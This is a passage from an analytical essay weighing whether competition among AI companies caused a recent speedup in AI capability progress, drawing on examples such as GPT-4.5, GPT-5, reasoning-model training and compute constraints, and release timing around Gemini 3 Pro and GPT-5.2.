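METR's estimate covers one company and involves a good deal of judgment. Globaia notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that the trend uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If the estimate is right, this speedup comes on top of the one in 2024 and has a different main cause. Adding post-training to a measure of progress would capture the effects of this speedup but wouldn't explain what caused it.

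### Whether competition caused the speedup

Progress sped up after the race to match ChatGPT began, but that doesn't show that the race caused the speedup. Stronger evidence would be internal budgets or plans in which a company moved people and compute into post-training in response to a rival. It would also help to know whether the companies under the most pressure moved first. And one would need some idea of what they would have done without the pressure, since a method as cheap and effective as reasoning training would attract a monopolist too.

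The available evidence comes from 2025, after the speedup had started, and the best example is GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute and relied more on post-training. If he is right, Anthropic's success helped push OpenAI toward post-training. But this is an outsider's reading of OpenAI's motives, and the company had already released a reasoning model, o1-preview, five months before GPT-4.5.

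The same article gives reasons for the shift that would also have applied to a company without competitors. Each GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last, and continuing that pattern would have required a pretraining run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments, and researchers had found a way to get more improvement from the same amount of compute.

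According to OpenAI's Pachocki, the company began working on reasoning models for a technical reason: GPT-4 turned out to be good at using chain-of-thought reasoning, which motivated work on drawing that ability out. On this account, reasoning training became worthwhile when pretraining had produced a strong enough base model, which fits the finding that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. But a company has reasons to present its research as driven by discovery, and even if the account is right, competition may still have made OpenAI pursue the work sooner.

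Competition affects when companies release models. The newsletter essay *OpenAI, Code Red, and GPT-5.2* says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and it describes GPT-5.2 as the result. The two models were released 23 days apart, on 18 November and 11 December 2025. That is too little time to develop a new training method, but enough to bring forward the release of a nearly finished model. At 14 points a year, releasing every model a month sooner would cause a one-time rise in the record of about 1.2 points and leave the slope unchanged.

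Competition can also have had only a small direct effect on the trend. Of the 13 models that set a record among reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one, and removing the three rival models would hardly change the trend. If competition steepened it, it must have done so mainly by making OpenAI work faster or invest more, which only internal documents could reveal. Rivals did spread the method quickly, as the release dates of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show, but that mostly affected how soon other companies caught up.
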